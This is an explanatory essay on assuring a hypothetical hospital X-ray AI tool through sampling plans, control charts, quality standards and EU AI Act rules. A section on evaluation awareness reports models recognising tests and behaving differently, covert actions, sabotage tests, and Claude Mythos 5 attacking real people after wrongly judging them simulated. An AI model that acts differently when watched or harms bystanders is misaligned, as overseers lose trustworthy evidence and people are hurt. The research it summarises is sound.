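A representative sample can still hide a serious weakness in one group of patients, just as the pooled rate for the three hospitals hid the smallest one's. So far, the claim about the tool has excluded portable machines, which staff take to patients who are too ill to move. Suppose the hospital wants to include them. They supply 20% of its positive cases, meaning X-rays that show a collapsed lung. The tool misses 15% of those, against 1.25% elsewhere. Its overall miss rate is:

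0.20 × 15% + 0.80 × 1.25% = 3% + 1% = 4%

The claim allows a miss rate of up to 5%, so the tool appears to meet it. But over a year the tool would miss about 146 of the hospital's 3,650 collapsed lungs, and about 110 of those misses would be among the fifth of patients whom staff X-rayed on portable machines.

The 59-case test from the verification plan would probably not expose this. A random sample of 59 positives contains about 12 portable cases, and the tool has a 14% chance of catching all 12. Catching them all would rule out only portable miss rates above 22%. To test the 5% limit for portable machines alone, the hospital needs 59 portable cases without a miss, by the same formula as before. Since one positive in five is portable, it has to collect about 59 / 0.20 = 295 positives, which would take about 30 days. A tool that misses 15% of portable cases has less than one chance in 10,000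 of passing that test.

Smaller groups take longer to test. If a quarter of the portable cases are small collapses, testing those alone requires 59 / 0.05 = 1,180 positives, or almost four months of X-rays. The hospital cannot test every combination of machine, age and illness. It should use the hazard analysis to choose a few groups before it sees any results, because if it tests enough groups, one will look bad by chance. Until the portable cases pass, the guard can keep sending them straight to a radiologist.

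### Testing people and tool together

Patients benefit only if a doctor acts on the tool's answer. Let *s* be the share of collapsed lungs that the tool flags, *a* the share of flagged ones that doctors confirm, and *b* the share of unflagged ones that doctors find anyway. Together, doctors and tool find:

*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

Suppose a tool flags 96% of collapsed lungs, and doctors confirm 95% of those and find 60% of the rest. Together they find 0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.60 = 93.6%. The hospital therefore misses 6.4% of collapsed lungs, but a test of the tool alone would measure only the 4% that the tool misses.

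Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, studied doctors using a real product of this kind, Fujifilm's CXR-AID, to detect air around the lung that makes it collapse (pneumothorax). They used X-rays of patients lying down at the University of Tokyo Hospital, and CT scans to determine which lungs had collapsed. Their sample had 114 sides of the chest with a collapse and 340 without. The software by itself found 61% of the collapses, including 97% of the large ones but only 45% of the small ones.

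Three specialists and three residents (doctors still in training) then read a selection of the X-rays. Each gave an answer, saw the software's coloured map of suspicious areas, and answered again:

| Readers | Collapses found alone | Found with the software | Healthy sides correctly cleared alone | Cleared with the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 46.8% | 57.3% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| Specialists | 65.6% | 68.0% | 90.9% | 95.6% |

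The residents found significantly more collapses with the software's help. The specialists did not, but they raised fewer false alarms. A hospital that knew only the software's own score could not have predicted either result. Even with help, the residents found slightly fewer collapses than the software did alone. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different selections of images, but the residents probably rejected some of the software's correct marks.

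Nakamura and colleagues also considered whether the software might be detecting chest drains instead of collapsed lungs. Patients had a drain in 45% of the cases it found and 42% of those it missed, so it does not seem to have relied on them.

Every doctor committed to an unaided answer before seeing the software's, so the study could not show whether doctors look less carefully when they expect help, which would lower *b*.

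A larger study has the same gap. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed 20 X-rays to 231 emergency doctors in Türkiye, first without and then with marks from a different product. When doctors had missed a subtle lung collapse, a correct mark led them to order a CT scan 62% of the time. But the researchers included no X-rays on which the software was wrong and none from a portable machine. They acknowledge that their results do not show how doctors respond to bad advice.

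Scoring an AI tool and its user separately is a poor substitute for testing them together. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* scored an AI system and an emergency doctor separately, then simulated combinations of their answers. It cautioned that this did not represent how a doctor would perform with the AI's help. Reader studies, which test doctors using the tool, come closer to real use, but the doctors know that someone is checking their answers and have no patients waiting. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* found that AI helped readers with widely different levels of experience, but still recommended randomised trials in everyday practice.

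### Trials in stages

The hospital can move towards everyday practice in steps. At first, the invented tool could show its flags only to the evaluators. Thirty days of this would supply the 295 positives without putting any patient at risk, but the evaluators would learn nothing about how doctors use the flags. Next, the radiologists on one day shift could see the flags while still reading every X-ray within an hour. The evaluators would measure how long patients with a collapsed lung wait and how many unflagged collapses the radiologists find. If those results are good, the hospital could extend the trial to nights, when fewer people are available to correct a mistake.

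The silent stage has to come before anyone depends on the tool. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions of the sepsis model silently, but the hospitals already relied on the alerts to care for patients, so the new version's alerts were live during the study. An alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture, which were part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the alerts could have made patients more likely to be counted as having sepsis. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch to the new version, which makes a large effect unlikely.

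The evaluation of the X-ray tool could go wrong in a similar way. If doctors order more CT scans for flagged patients, they will find more small collapses in those patients, while similar collapses in unflagged patients go unnoticed. The tool's hit rate would then look better than it is. The evaluators can prevent this by checking a random sample of unflagged X-rays just as thoroughly.

The US Air Force also introduces equipment in stages. After a system passes its operational test, the Air Force declares an initial capability once an ordinary unit can use it effectively. The National Academies report that full capability, for every intended mission and environment, often comes several years later. A hospital could similarly decide in advance, in writing, what the tool must achieve before each expansion of its use and when to switch it off. A successful trial is evidence only for the version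 and working arrangements it tested, so later changes need new evidence.

### General-purpose models

The procedure assumes that someone can describe how the system will be used. The provider of a general-purpose model cannot do this, because its customers may use the same model to write software, teach children or summarise medical records. OpenAI publishes documents about its models called system cards. Szpruch described the performance evaluations in them as "very generic", though useful as a first step. NIST also warns that a system that works well in an evaluation may do worse in settings where people interact with it differently.

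The customer therefore has to do most of the validation. Suppose the invented hospital uses a general-purpose model to summarise radiologists' reports. The provider may publish excellent scores on medical exams, but those exams do not test whether the model sometimes drops the "no" from "no collapsed lung". The hospital can find out by comparing a few hundred summaries with the original reports. The provider can help by listing the uses it has tested, so that customers know which uses they will have to test themselves.

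A customer such as a hospital can't easily test whether a model would deceive its users or sabotage their work in rare circumstances. Providers and specialist evaluators look for such behaviour in alignment evaluations, where they place the model in invented situations and observe what it does. The results apply to real use only if the model would behave the same way there.

### When a model recognises a test

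The X-ray tool gives the same answer to the same image whether or not anyone is testing it. A large language model can pick up clues that a situation is artificial, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in December 2026 that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

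This could greatly weaken the inference from test to use, for the same reason that a good overall score was weak evidence about portable machines. Suppose a model never misbehaves in an evaluation of 1,000 cases. If it behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, the result rules out a misbehaviour rate above 0.3%. But suppose suspicion changes its behaviour, and it suspects a test in 960 of the cases but seldom in real use. Then only the other 40 cases are evidence about real use, and they rule out only rates above about 7%.

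The calculation is a worst case. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, and even a model that believes this may behave no differently. If the model is just as suspicious in real use, the test may still be representative. But the 40 cases may be unusually easy, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25*, a research round-up, describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI models. Removing signs that the model had recognised a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such signs lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The size of the effect in current models is uncertain, because the models tested are older and editing a model's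 reasoning may affect it in other ways.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a separate measure based on the model's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports that 43% of the model's audit transcripts received a score meaning that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because without knowing which way the behavior changed, nobody can tell whether the audit was too optimistic or too pessimistic.

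Awareness of being tested can make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

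Newer models behaved better in this kind of test, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the competing explanations as improved training and the models' awareness that they were being tested. Either could produce good behaviour in a test, so good behaviour alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

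### What evaluators propose

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning. This is sensible because a model that wrongly treats real people as simulated in a test could make the same mistake in use. A failed test should therefore count for more than a passed one.

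AISI has tried to make its tests harder for models to distinguish from real use. It built a tool that simulates realistic working environments, and in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models as research assistants in an imaginary AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. Efforts at realism have had limited success so far. In a later round of sabotage tests, AISI found that every model could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked. Models may not do this unprompted, but evaluators can't rely on that.

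Evaluators could also measure the effect of awareness directly, by suppressing the internal activity that represents "this is a test" and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deception, argues that outside evaluators need enough access to a model's internals to do the same. This approach looks like the most promising of the proposals because it addresses the difference between test and use instead of trying to hide the test, but it depends on finding all the relevant activity. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

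In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien recommends keeping models' reasoning readable, giving independent evaluators meaningful access, and strengthening safeguards after release. The safeguards matter most where the evidence is weakest, because a safeguard such as the £100 limit on an agent's spending works the same way whether or not the agent suspects it is being tested.

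## Quality control and quality management borrowed from manufacturing

Factories once controlled quality by inspecting items at the end of the production line and throwing out the bad ones, which is what people usually picture when they think of AI assurance as quality control. Since the 1920s, manufacturers have put more and more effort into the stages before inspection. Some of the methods they developed are statistical, and these suit an AI system fairly well once someone has decided what counts as an item. The others are rules for running an organisation. European law will soon require such rules from the makers of many AI systems, although they provide much weaker evidence about any one system than the statistical methods do.

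### From inspection to prevention

Factories that made interchangeable parts needed every part to fit every other. At first, inspectors compared each part with an ideal one, but no two parts match exactly. From about 1840, manufacturers set tolerance limits instead, and inspectors used gauges to check that each part was within them. The factory scrapped or reworked any part outside the limits.

Checking every part is expensive and sometimes impossible. For example, a factory can't test every fuse by blowing it and still have fuses to sell. In the 1920s, engineers in the Bell telephone system developed two statistical alternatives. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked on acceptance sampling, in which an inspector tests a random sample from a batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the result. Walter Shewhart invented the control chart, on which workers plot the results of small,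 regular samples during production.

Shewhart's *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931) distinguishes variation that is always present, because many small causes produce it, from variation that has a particular cause, such as a worn cutting tool. Shewhart drew limits three standard deviations above and below the average. Under his method, workers look for a particular cause when a result falls outside the limits and otherwise leave the machine alone. They may then discover a worn tool before it has ruined many parts.

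W. Edwards Deming, who edited Shewhart's lectures and taught statistical methods in Japan from 1950, told managers to stop depending on inspection to achieve quality. This is one of the fourteen points in his *Out of the Crisis* (1986). By the time an inspector rejects a part, the factory has already paid to make it, and rejecting it does not fix the cause of the defect. Deming wanted managers to improve the design, the materials and the training instead. He allowed exceptions, such as complicated microchips. Their makers cannot avoid producing some defective chips, and customers cannot accept any, so the makers have to test every one.

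In 1956, Armand Feigenbaum proposed "total quality control", which made the design, purchasing and sales departments responsible for quality too. AI assurance modelled on manufacturing can therefore begin before the system is finished. The makers of the hypothetical X-ray tool follow Deming's advice when they have two radiologists label every training image, or refuse a set of images because nobody knows which machines took them. A team that only tests the finished tool is relying on final inspection, a practice manufacturers have been trying to move away from for decades.

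### Acceptance sampling on the X-ray tool

The 59-case test in the hypothetical tool's verification plan, which allows no misses, is an acceptance-sampling plan. Inspectors judge a plan by its operating characteristic, which is the chance of acceptance at each true defect rate:

| True miss rate | Chance that the plan accepts the tool |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% |
| 0.5% | 74% |
| 1% | 55% |
| 3% | 17% |
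| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.2% |

The hospital has a 5% risk of accepting a tool that misses 5% of collapsed lungs, which statisticians call the consumer's risk. The producer's risk, the chance that the plan rejects a good product, is high here. A tool that misses only 1% of cases, well within the 5% limit, fails about 45% of the time.

In manufacturing, a buyer and a seller can agree on both risks before they choose a plan. Suppose the hospital and the makers want each risk to be no more than 5%. They could test the tool on 181 collapsed lungs and accept it if it misses no more than four. This plan would accept a tool with a 5% miss rate 4.9% of the time and reject one with a 1% miss rate 3.6% of the time. Collecting the sample would take about 18 days instead of six, but the extra time seems worth it to avoid rejecting a good tool.

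Deming disliked acceptance sampling because a buyer who uses it plans to let some defects through. He argued that when the defect rate is stable, a factory minimises its average cost by inspecting either everything or nothing. It should inspect every item if the defect rate is above *k*₁/*k*₂ and no items if the rate is below that, where *k*₁ is the cost of inspecting one item and *k*₂ is the cost of letting one defective item through.

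The invented hospital could use this rule to decide whether radiologists should keep reading unflagged X-rays. It takes 3,500 X-rays a week, of which 70 show a collapsed lung. If the tool misses 3% of those and flags 10% of the rest, it leaves 3,089 X-rays unflagged. On average, 2.1 of them show a collapsed lung, a defect rate of about one in 1,470. If a reading costs £10, the hospital should read every unflagged X-ray as long as a missed collapse costs more than about £14,700. Most hospitals would probably put the cost higher, because a missed collapse could kill the patient. The rule only works if people can put a price on the harm, and it leaves out the other diseases a radiologist might notice on the same X-ray.

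### A weekly control chart

Acceptance sampling supports a decision at one moment. To find out whether the tool keeps working, the hospital could plot the share of collapsed lungs it misses each week. Suppose the first 20 weeks give a usual miss rate of 3%. With 70 positive cases a week, Shewhart's upper limit is the usual rate plus three standard deviations:

0.03 + 3 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 70) = 0.03 + 0.061 = 9.1%

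Since 9.1% of 70 is 6.4, the alarm goes off at seven misses. The lower limit would be below zero, so a single good week can never be evidence that the tool has improved.

If the miss rate stays at 3%, seven or more misses occur by chance in about one week in 200, so the hospital would investigate a false alarm roughly once every four years. If the miss rate doubles to 6%, each week has a 12.6% chance of setting off the alarm. The alarm would then take about eight weeks on average to go off, and more than 16 weeks in roughly one case in eight. In eight weeks the tool would miss about 33 collapsed lungs, twice as many as usual.

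The hospital can shorten the wait by accepting more false alarms:

| Misses that set off the alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 199 weeks | 7.9 weeks |
| 6 | 54 weeks | 4.1 weeks |
| 5 | 17 weeks | 2.4 weeks |

Shewhart chose three standard deviations because it worked economically in factories, where stopping a line to look for a fault costs money. But if an investigation at the hospital takes one afternoon, it is reasonable to accept three false alarms a year to notice a doubling more than five weeks sooner. Another option is a cumulative sum chart, which adds up small excesses from week to week and usually detects a modest change faster than a chart that treats each week separately.

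Any such chart is slow to detect a change when there are few cases. The smallest of the three hospitals in the tool's claim sees only 14 collapsed lungs a week. The same formula sets its alarm at three misses in a week, and the chart would take about 21 weeks to detect a doubling of the miss rate from 3% to 6%. Pooling the three hospitals' results would be faster, but could again hide a problem at the smallest one.

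Staying within a control chart's limits also doesn't show that a process meets its specification, because Shewhart's limits are calculated from the process itself. If the tool had missed 8% of collapsed lungs from the start, its upper limit would be 17.7%, and its miss rate could stay below that for years while exceeding the claimed 5%. The hospital therefore needs an acceptance test as well as a chart.

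The opposite mistake is to treat the 5% limit as a weekly alarm. A tool with a steady miss rate of 3% will miss more than 5% in about one week in six by chance. If the makers changed the tool's settings after every such week, they would be reacting to noise. Deming called this tampering and showed that it makes a stable process more variable.

### Counting the misses

The chart depends on knowing the true diagnosis for every X-ray, including the unflagged ones. A factory inspector with a gauge can usually tell at once whether a part is too wide, but checking for a collapsed lung takes a careful reading by two radiologists, or a CT scan.

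Checking a sample of the unflagged X-rays would save work but reveal very little. If radiologists re-read a tenth of them, or 309 a week, they would find one missed collapse every five weeks on average, so they would need a long time to tell a 3% miss rate from a 6% one.

In this hospital a radiologist eventually reads every X-ray, so the ordinary reports could supply the diagnoses with almost no extra work. But radiologists also miss some collapses, and they may look less carefully at unflagged X-rays. Suppose they find 60% of the collapses the tool misses. The chart would then include about 1.3 of the 2.1 misses in an average week. If the tool's miss rate doubled, but the radiologists had come to trust it and found only 30% of its misses, the chart would still show about 1.3 a week, even though more patients would have a collapse that nobody found. To detect this, the hospital could regularly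 give some unflagged X-rays to two radiologists who don't know the tool's answer, and include a few known collapses to measure how many they find.

### Identical copies and varied outputs

When a factory makes a thousand thermometers, each is slightly different, so testing 50 of them reveals something about the production line. Copies of the X-ray tool are identical, so testing a second copy adds nothing. If one copy misses a faint collapse on an image, the copies in every other hospital will miss it on that image too. A hospital that rejects the tool cannot get a better copy until the makers fix the fault in the design, which includes the training data.

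There are small exceptions, such as when a hospital installs the wrong version or connects the tool to a machine that compresses its images. These errors resemble production faults because they affect only some copies. Each hospital can look for them by checking the version number and running a few images with known answers.

Because copies of software are identical, one defect can cause harm more widely than a manufacturing fault. A worn cutting tool spoils the parts from one machine, and the factory may be able to recall them, but a bad software update can reach every hospital that uses the software on the same day. A correction can also reach all of those hospitals quickly, which is not possible with faulty thermometers.

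The tool's answers are more like manufactured goods. Patients differ, so some answers are right and others are wrong, and a hospital can sample them much as an inspector samples parts. Acceptance sampling and control charts therefore work if each answer about an X-ray counts as one item. The comparison fits even better for a language model that picks its words partly at random, because it may give both a good and a bad answer to the same question.

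But the usual formulas assume that defects are independent and that the mix of items stays about the same. An AI system's errors tend to cluster in certain kinds of cases. In the earlier example, portable machines supplied a fifth of the positive cases and most of the misses. If a flu outbreak fills the wards and staff use those machines more, the overall miss rate can rise even though the tool has not changed. The alarm would be justified, because patients would be worse served, but an engineer would find no fault in the latest update.

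Manufacturers also start with a specification that defines a defect. A sampling plan doesn't help when nobody can say which outputs are defective, as with much of the work people give to general-purpose models. Sampling can't show that the specification was right either. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, might have passed quality control for years if its outputs had been checked against its developer's definition of sepsis.

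### Managing the organisation

A quality management system makes people responsible for removing the faults that statistical methods find. The best-known standard for such systems is ISO 9001, first published in 1987, which applies to any industry. An organisation that follows it sets quality objectives, documents how its staff work, keeps records, audits itself and looks for the causes of its failures. The standard is based on a cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting, which Deming developed from Shewhart's work.

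ISO 9001 requires the makers of an X-ray tool to identify customer and legal requirements and to have a way of meeting them, but it does not set standards for the product itself, such as a maximum miss rate.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to organisations that develop, provide or use AI. They must assess the risks of their AI systems and the effects on people, then choose controls from an annex and explain any they leave out. Both the company that makes an AI tool and a hospital that only uses it can be certified to the standard.

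The European Union chose not to build on ISO/IEC 42001. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, reports that in May 2024 the EU's AI Office found gaps between that standard and the final AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. European standards bodies therefore wrote a new standard for the Act. A likely reason for the gaps is that ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set many of its own objectives, whereas the Act sets requirements to protect people outside the organisation.

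### Article 17 of the AI Act

Article 17 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a documented quality management system. (The provider is normally the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name.) The European Commission's *Article 17* summarises its scope as design, development, testing, risk management and data handling. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the detailed list, and its first items cover most of the vocabulary of assurance:

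| What the provider needs procedures for | What the X-ray tool's makers might write down |
|---|---|
| Complying with the law and managing modifications | Who decides whether a retrained model needs a new assessment |
| Design, design control and design verification | How they check the guard's three rules |
| Development, quality control and quality assurance | Two radiologists label every image, and a third re-reads a sample |
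| Examination, testing and validation before, during and after development | When they run the acceptance test, and how often they repeat it |

The requirement in the last row makes testing during development a legal duty, so a provider that tested only the finished product would not comply. In this respect the Act is closer to Deming's approach than to end-of-line inspection.

Article 17, however, covers procedures. Other articles set the requirements for the system itself, and one of them requires an appropriate level of accuracy without giving a number. A number for the X-ray tool still has to come from a hazard analysis like the hospital's.

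### EN 18286

The new European standard is EN 18286, called prEN 18286 in draft. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. They wrote "This standard changes everything" when they announced its publication in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

On 14 October 2026 the European Commission listed EN 18286 in the EU's *Official Journal*, which made it a harmonised standard. Authorities presume that a provider who follows a harmonised standard complies with the legal requirements it covers. For EN 18286, these are mainly the requirements of Article 17, on quality management systems. A maker of X-ray tools who follows the standard can expect authorities to accept its quality management system, but gets no presumption that the tool is accurate.

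The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, describes EN 18286 as the only harmonised standard so far, with standards for the other requirements still in development. A provider therefore has an officially recognised way to show that it is well organised, but no equivalent way yet to show that its system is accurate or robust. The Commission has not asked for standards on general-purpose models. It points their developers to a code of practice, which does not bring the same presumption of conformity.

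The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 is a good guide to the standard's approach, although the final text differs in places. It takes much of its management vocabulary from ISO/IEC, including the definition of corrective action as removing the cause of a failure so that it does not happen again. If the invented tool missed collapses in patients lying down, treating a patient it had missed would be a correction, while collecting more images of people lying down and retraining the model would be corrective action.

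The draft defines quality as compliance with the Act's requirements for providers, which departs from the quality tradition. Deming defined quality by what customers need now and later. The draft's narrower definition is easier to audit, and it includes protection for people who are not customers, such as patients. But a tool could comply and still be of little use to a radiologist.

The draft's clause on verification and validation takes up about a page. Other clauses cover data, suppliers, changes, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. Providers don't need a separate system to meet these requirements. Makers of medical devices commonly follow ISO 13485, a quality standard for their industry, and the draft encourages them to add the new requirements to their existing procedures.

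### The postponed dates

Article 17 does not apply yet. In May 2023, the Commission asked for the supporting standards to be ready by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing. In response, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates for high-risk systems. It came into force on 27 July 2026.

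| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The X-ray tool would be a medical device, so its makers would have until August 2028 to meet the new duties, a date that the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) confirms for AI under the medical device rules. If they sell the first copy before then, they can keep selling the same model without meeting those duties until they significantly change its design. This spares them from redoing old work, but it could also give them a reason to put off improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

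The Omnibus also made the duty lighter for smaller firms. Providers can scale their quality management system to their size, and all small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified version that the Act had reserved for the smallest. Under the regulation, they must still keep the rigour needed to make their systems comply. That condition makes sense, because a small company's tool can miss as many collapsed lungs as a large company's.

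The rules for medical devices may change again. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes a Commission proposal of 16 December 2025 that would take medical devices out of most of the AI Act and leave them to their own legislation. The Omnibus made a similar change for machinery but not for medical devices.

### Certifying an organisation and judging a system

A company can pay an outside firm to audit its quality management system and certify that it conforms to ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation bodies check the certifying firms. The auditors read procedures, interview staff and compare a sample of records with what the procedures require. A certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that the company has working procedures for the activities it covers.

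Passing an audit of a company's quality management system is weak evidence about a particular product. Suppose a company makes an AI tool that detects collapsed lungs, and its procedure requires every new version to pass a test before release. Managers have set the limit at 15% of cases missed, and the latest version misses 12%. The staff ran the test, recorded the result and got the right signature, so an auditor might find nothing wrong. The tool would still miss more than twice as many cases as the hospital using it can accept.

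One certificate can also cover several products made under the same certified system. If the same company sells a tool for broken wrists that works very well, a hospital that saw only the certificate could not tell which of the two tools was the good one.

Under the AI Act procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, assessors examine the provider's quality management system separately from the AI system's technical documentation. One quality management system can cover several AI systems, but the provider has to submit documentation for each. For medical devices, the Omnibus requires the assessment to cover both the Act's requirements for the system and the Article 17 quality management system.

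Following the same principle, the hospital should ask for the certificate before it buys, and also ask which products and sites it covers, what limit the makers set for the miss rate, and what the latest version scored. Audited records make the answers easier to believe. If the makers report three misses in 181 test cases, a working quality system is a reason to think they reported every miss.

### Whether certification improves results

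Research on ISO 9001 and related standards offers some support for certification, mostly because of its association with better business results. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Companies that adopted ISO 9001 were much more likely to survive than similar companies that did not, and the surviving adopters' sales, jobs and pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

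Matching cannot remove every difference between the two groups. Managers who seek a certificate may already have been better at their jobs, and a company that expects to grow has more reason to pay for one.

Terlaak and King (2006) tested a different explanation in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard*. They followed American factories over 11 years and found that factories grew faster after they were certified, but that operational improvements did not account for the growth. The effect was larger where buyers found it harder to learn about suppliers. This suggests that much of a certificate's value to a company comes from reassuring customers.

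That finding gives hospitals a reason for caution, because buyers who cannot easily judge an AI tool are the most likely to be swayed by a certificate, whether or not the tool is any good. Neither study was about AI or measured how often the companies' products failed. ISO/IEC 42001 is three years old and EN 18286 a few months old, so researchers have had little time to find out whether certified developers build systems that make fewer mistakes. They could test this by comparing the miss rates of similar tools from certified and uncertified companies on the same X-rays.

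## Renewing assurance as the system and its surroundings change

A test result describes one version of a system, with the users and inputs it had at the time. The claim about the invented X-ray tool is therefore limited to twelve months at three named hospitals. But the claim could become false long before then, and the hospitals might not notice, because the tool would look the same on the radiologists' screens.

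### Why evidence expires

Changes to the model, its inputs or its users can all make earlier evidence less relevant:

| What changes | Invented example | Evidence that may no longer hold | Evidence that should still hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The makers update the model | They retrain it on more images of patients lying down | The counts of misses and false alarms | Tests of the guard's rules |
| A supplier changes something without notice | The manufacturer of the X-ray machines alters how they sharpen images | The counts of misses and false alarms | Records of who labelled the training images |
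| The inputs drift | Staff use portable machines for more patients | The overall miss rate | The miss rate for each type of machine |
| People rely on the tool differently | Radiologists look less carefully at unflagged X-rays | Results for doctors and tool together | The tool's own miss rate |

Unannounced changes are a particular risk when a company supplies AI as an online service, because it can replace the model without touching the customer's computers. The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard on assurance leaves out such services, but it allows a claim that a system will keep a property continuously, supported by smaller claims about the system's life cycle. A hospital can therefore use the standard's terms to make such a claim about an online service, but it needs its own way to detect changes to the model.

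A simple way for a hospital to detect changes to its X-ray tool is to run the same 20 stored X-rays through it every night. The tool gives the same answer to the same image, so a different score means that something in the system has changed. The hospital would still have to find out whether the change matters. This method works less well for a language model whose answers vary even when nobody has changed it.

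Drift means a change in a system's inputs or surroundings that makes earlier evidence less relevant. Suppose the hospital had extended the claim to portable machines, which supplied a fifth of its positive cases, because the tool missed only 4% overall. If their share doubles to 40%, the earlier miss rates of 15% on portable machines and 1.25% elsewhere give an overall rate of:

0.40 × 15% + 0.60 × 1.25% = 6.75%

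This is above the claimed 5%, although the model hasn't changed. The claim becomes false once portable machines supply more than about 27% of the positive cases. The hospital can watch for this by counting how many of its X-rays come from portable machines, which gives an earlier warning than waiting for misses to appear on a control chart.

A change in how people use the tool is harder to see. Suppose the tool leaves 4% of collapsed lungs unflagged, and doctors who have come to trust it find only 30% of those instead of 60%. The hospital will then miss about 44 more collapsed lungs a year.

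Assurance providers at a summit in Glasgow said that most of their work concerned systems not yet in use, and that monitoring after release was the service customers requested least. Pratt reports their comments in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, helped to host the summit.

### What to do after a change

Suppose the makers of the invented tool retrain it on 5,000 more images of patients lying down. The hospital should first list the claims that the new version could make false. These include the limits on misses and false alarms, and the claim that radiologists can keep up on a busy night, because a version that flags more X-rays would change the queue. The new version cannot make the claims about the guard's rules false.

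Next, the hospital decides which evidence still holds. It can keep the tests of the guard and the records for the old training images, but the makers need to supply records for the 5,000 new ones. The simulation of a busy night assumed a certain number of flags, so someone has to run it again unless the new version raises about as many.

The hospital then repeats the rest. It has to test more than just patients who were lying down, because retraining a model can change its answers for anyone. It should also run the old and new versions on the same X-rays. Suppose each version misses six of 200 collapsed lungs, but only two of the misses are the same. The new version has missed four patients whom the old one caught, which the hospital would not see by comparing totals. If all four had small collapses at the top of the lung, the makers have found a new weakness.

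Before any of this happens, the hospital needs to decide what would make it stop using the flags. For example, it might write down that it will switch them off if the guard fails once, if the nightly scores change without notice, or if an investigation confirms a miss rate above 5%. It should also name the person on each shift who can switch them off. Without a written rule, staff can dismiss every miss as unusual and keep using the flags.

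A stopping rule also depends on people still being able to do the work without the system. If the hospital cuts the night shift because the tool is doing well, it may no longer have enough radiologists to read every X-ray in turn.

### Reusing one test

Makers who try several versions weaken the 59-case test, which each bad version has about a 5% chance of passing. If the results are independent, all of *k* bad versions fail with probability 0.95ᵏ, so at least one passes with probability 1 − 0.95ᵏ:

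| Bad versions tested | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

A hospital that sees only the last result, 59 out of 59, cannot tell whether it came from the first attempt or the tenth. The hospital should ask the makers how many versions they tested.

The makers can lower these figures with a stricter test, but not with fresh X-rays alone, because a bad version would still have a 5% chance of passing each new test. If they expect up to ten attempts and want a total risk of 5%, they can allow each attempt a risk of 0.5%, which requires 104 cases without a miss instead of 59. The stricter test would also fail more good tools, since one that misses only 1% of cases would pass just 35% of the time. A larger test that allows a few misses would be fairer.

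Fresh X-rays also prevent the makers from tuning the tool to the test images. A tool that misses 5% of collapsed lungs will miss about three of the 59. If the makers see which three and retrain the tool until it flags them, the next version may pass while still missing almost 5% of collapsed lungs in other patients. After enough rounds, a pass on those 59 images is almost no evidence of how well the tool works on other patients. An independent tester can slow this tuning by keeping the images secret and reporting only whether the tool passed.

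The 40% figure assumes that the versions fail independently. Successive versions of one model usually share weaknesses, so if nobody learns from the failures, the true chance for ten versions is between 5% and 40%. If the makers learn the test images, the chance could be much higher.

### Approving changes in advance

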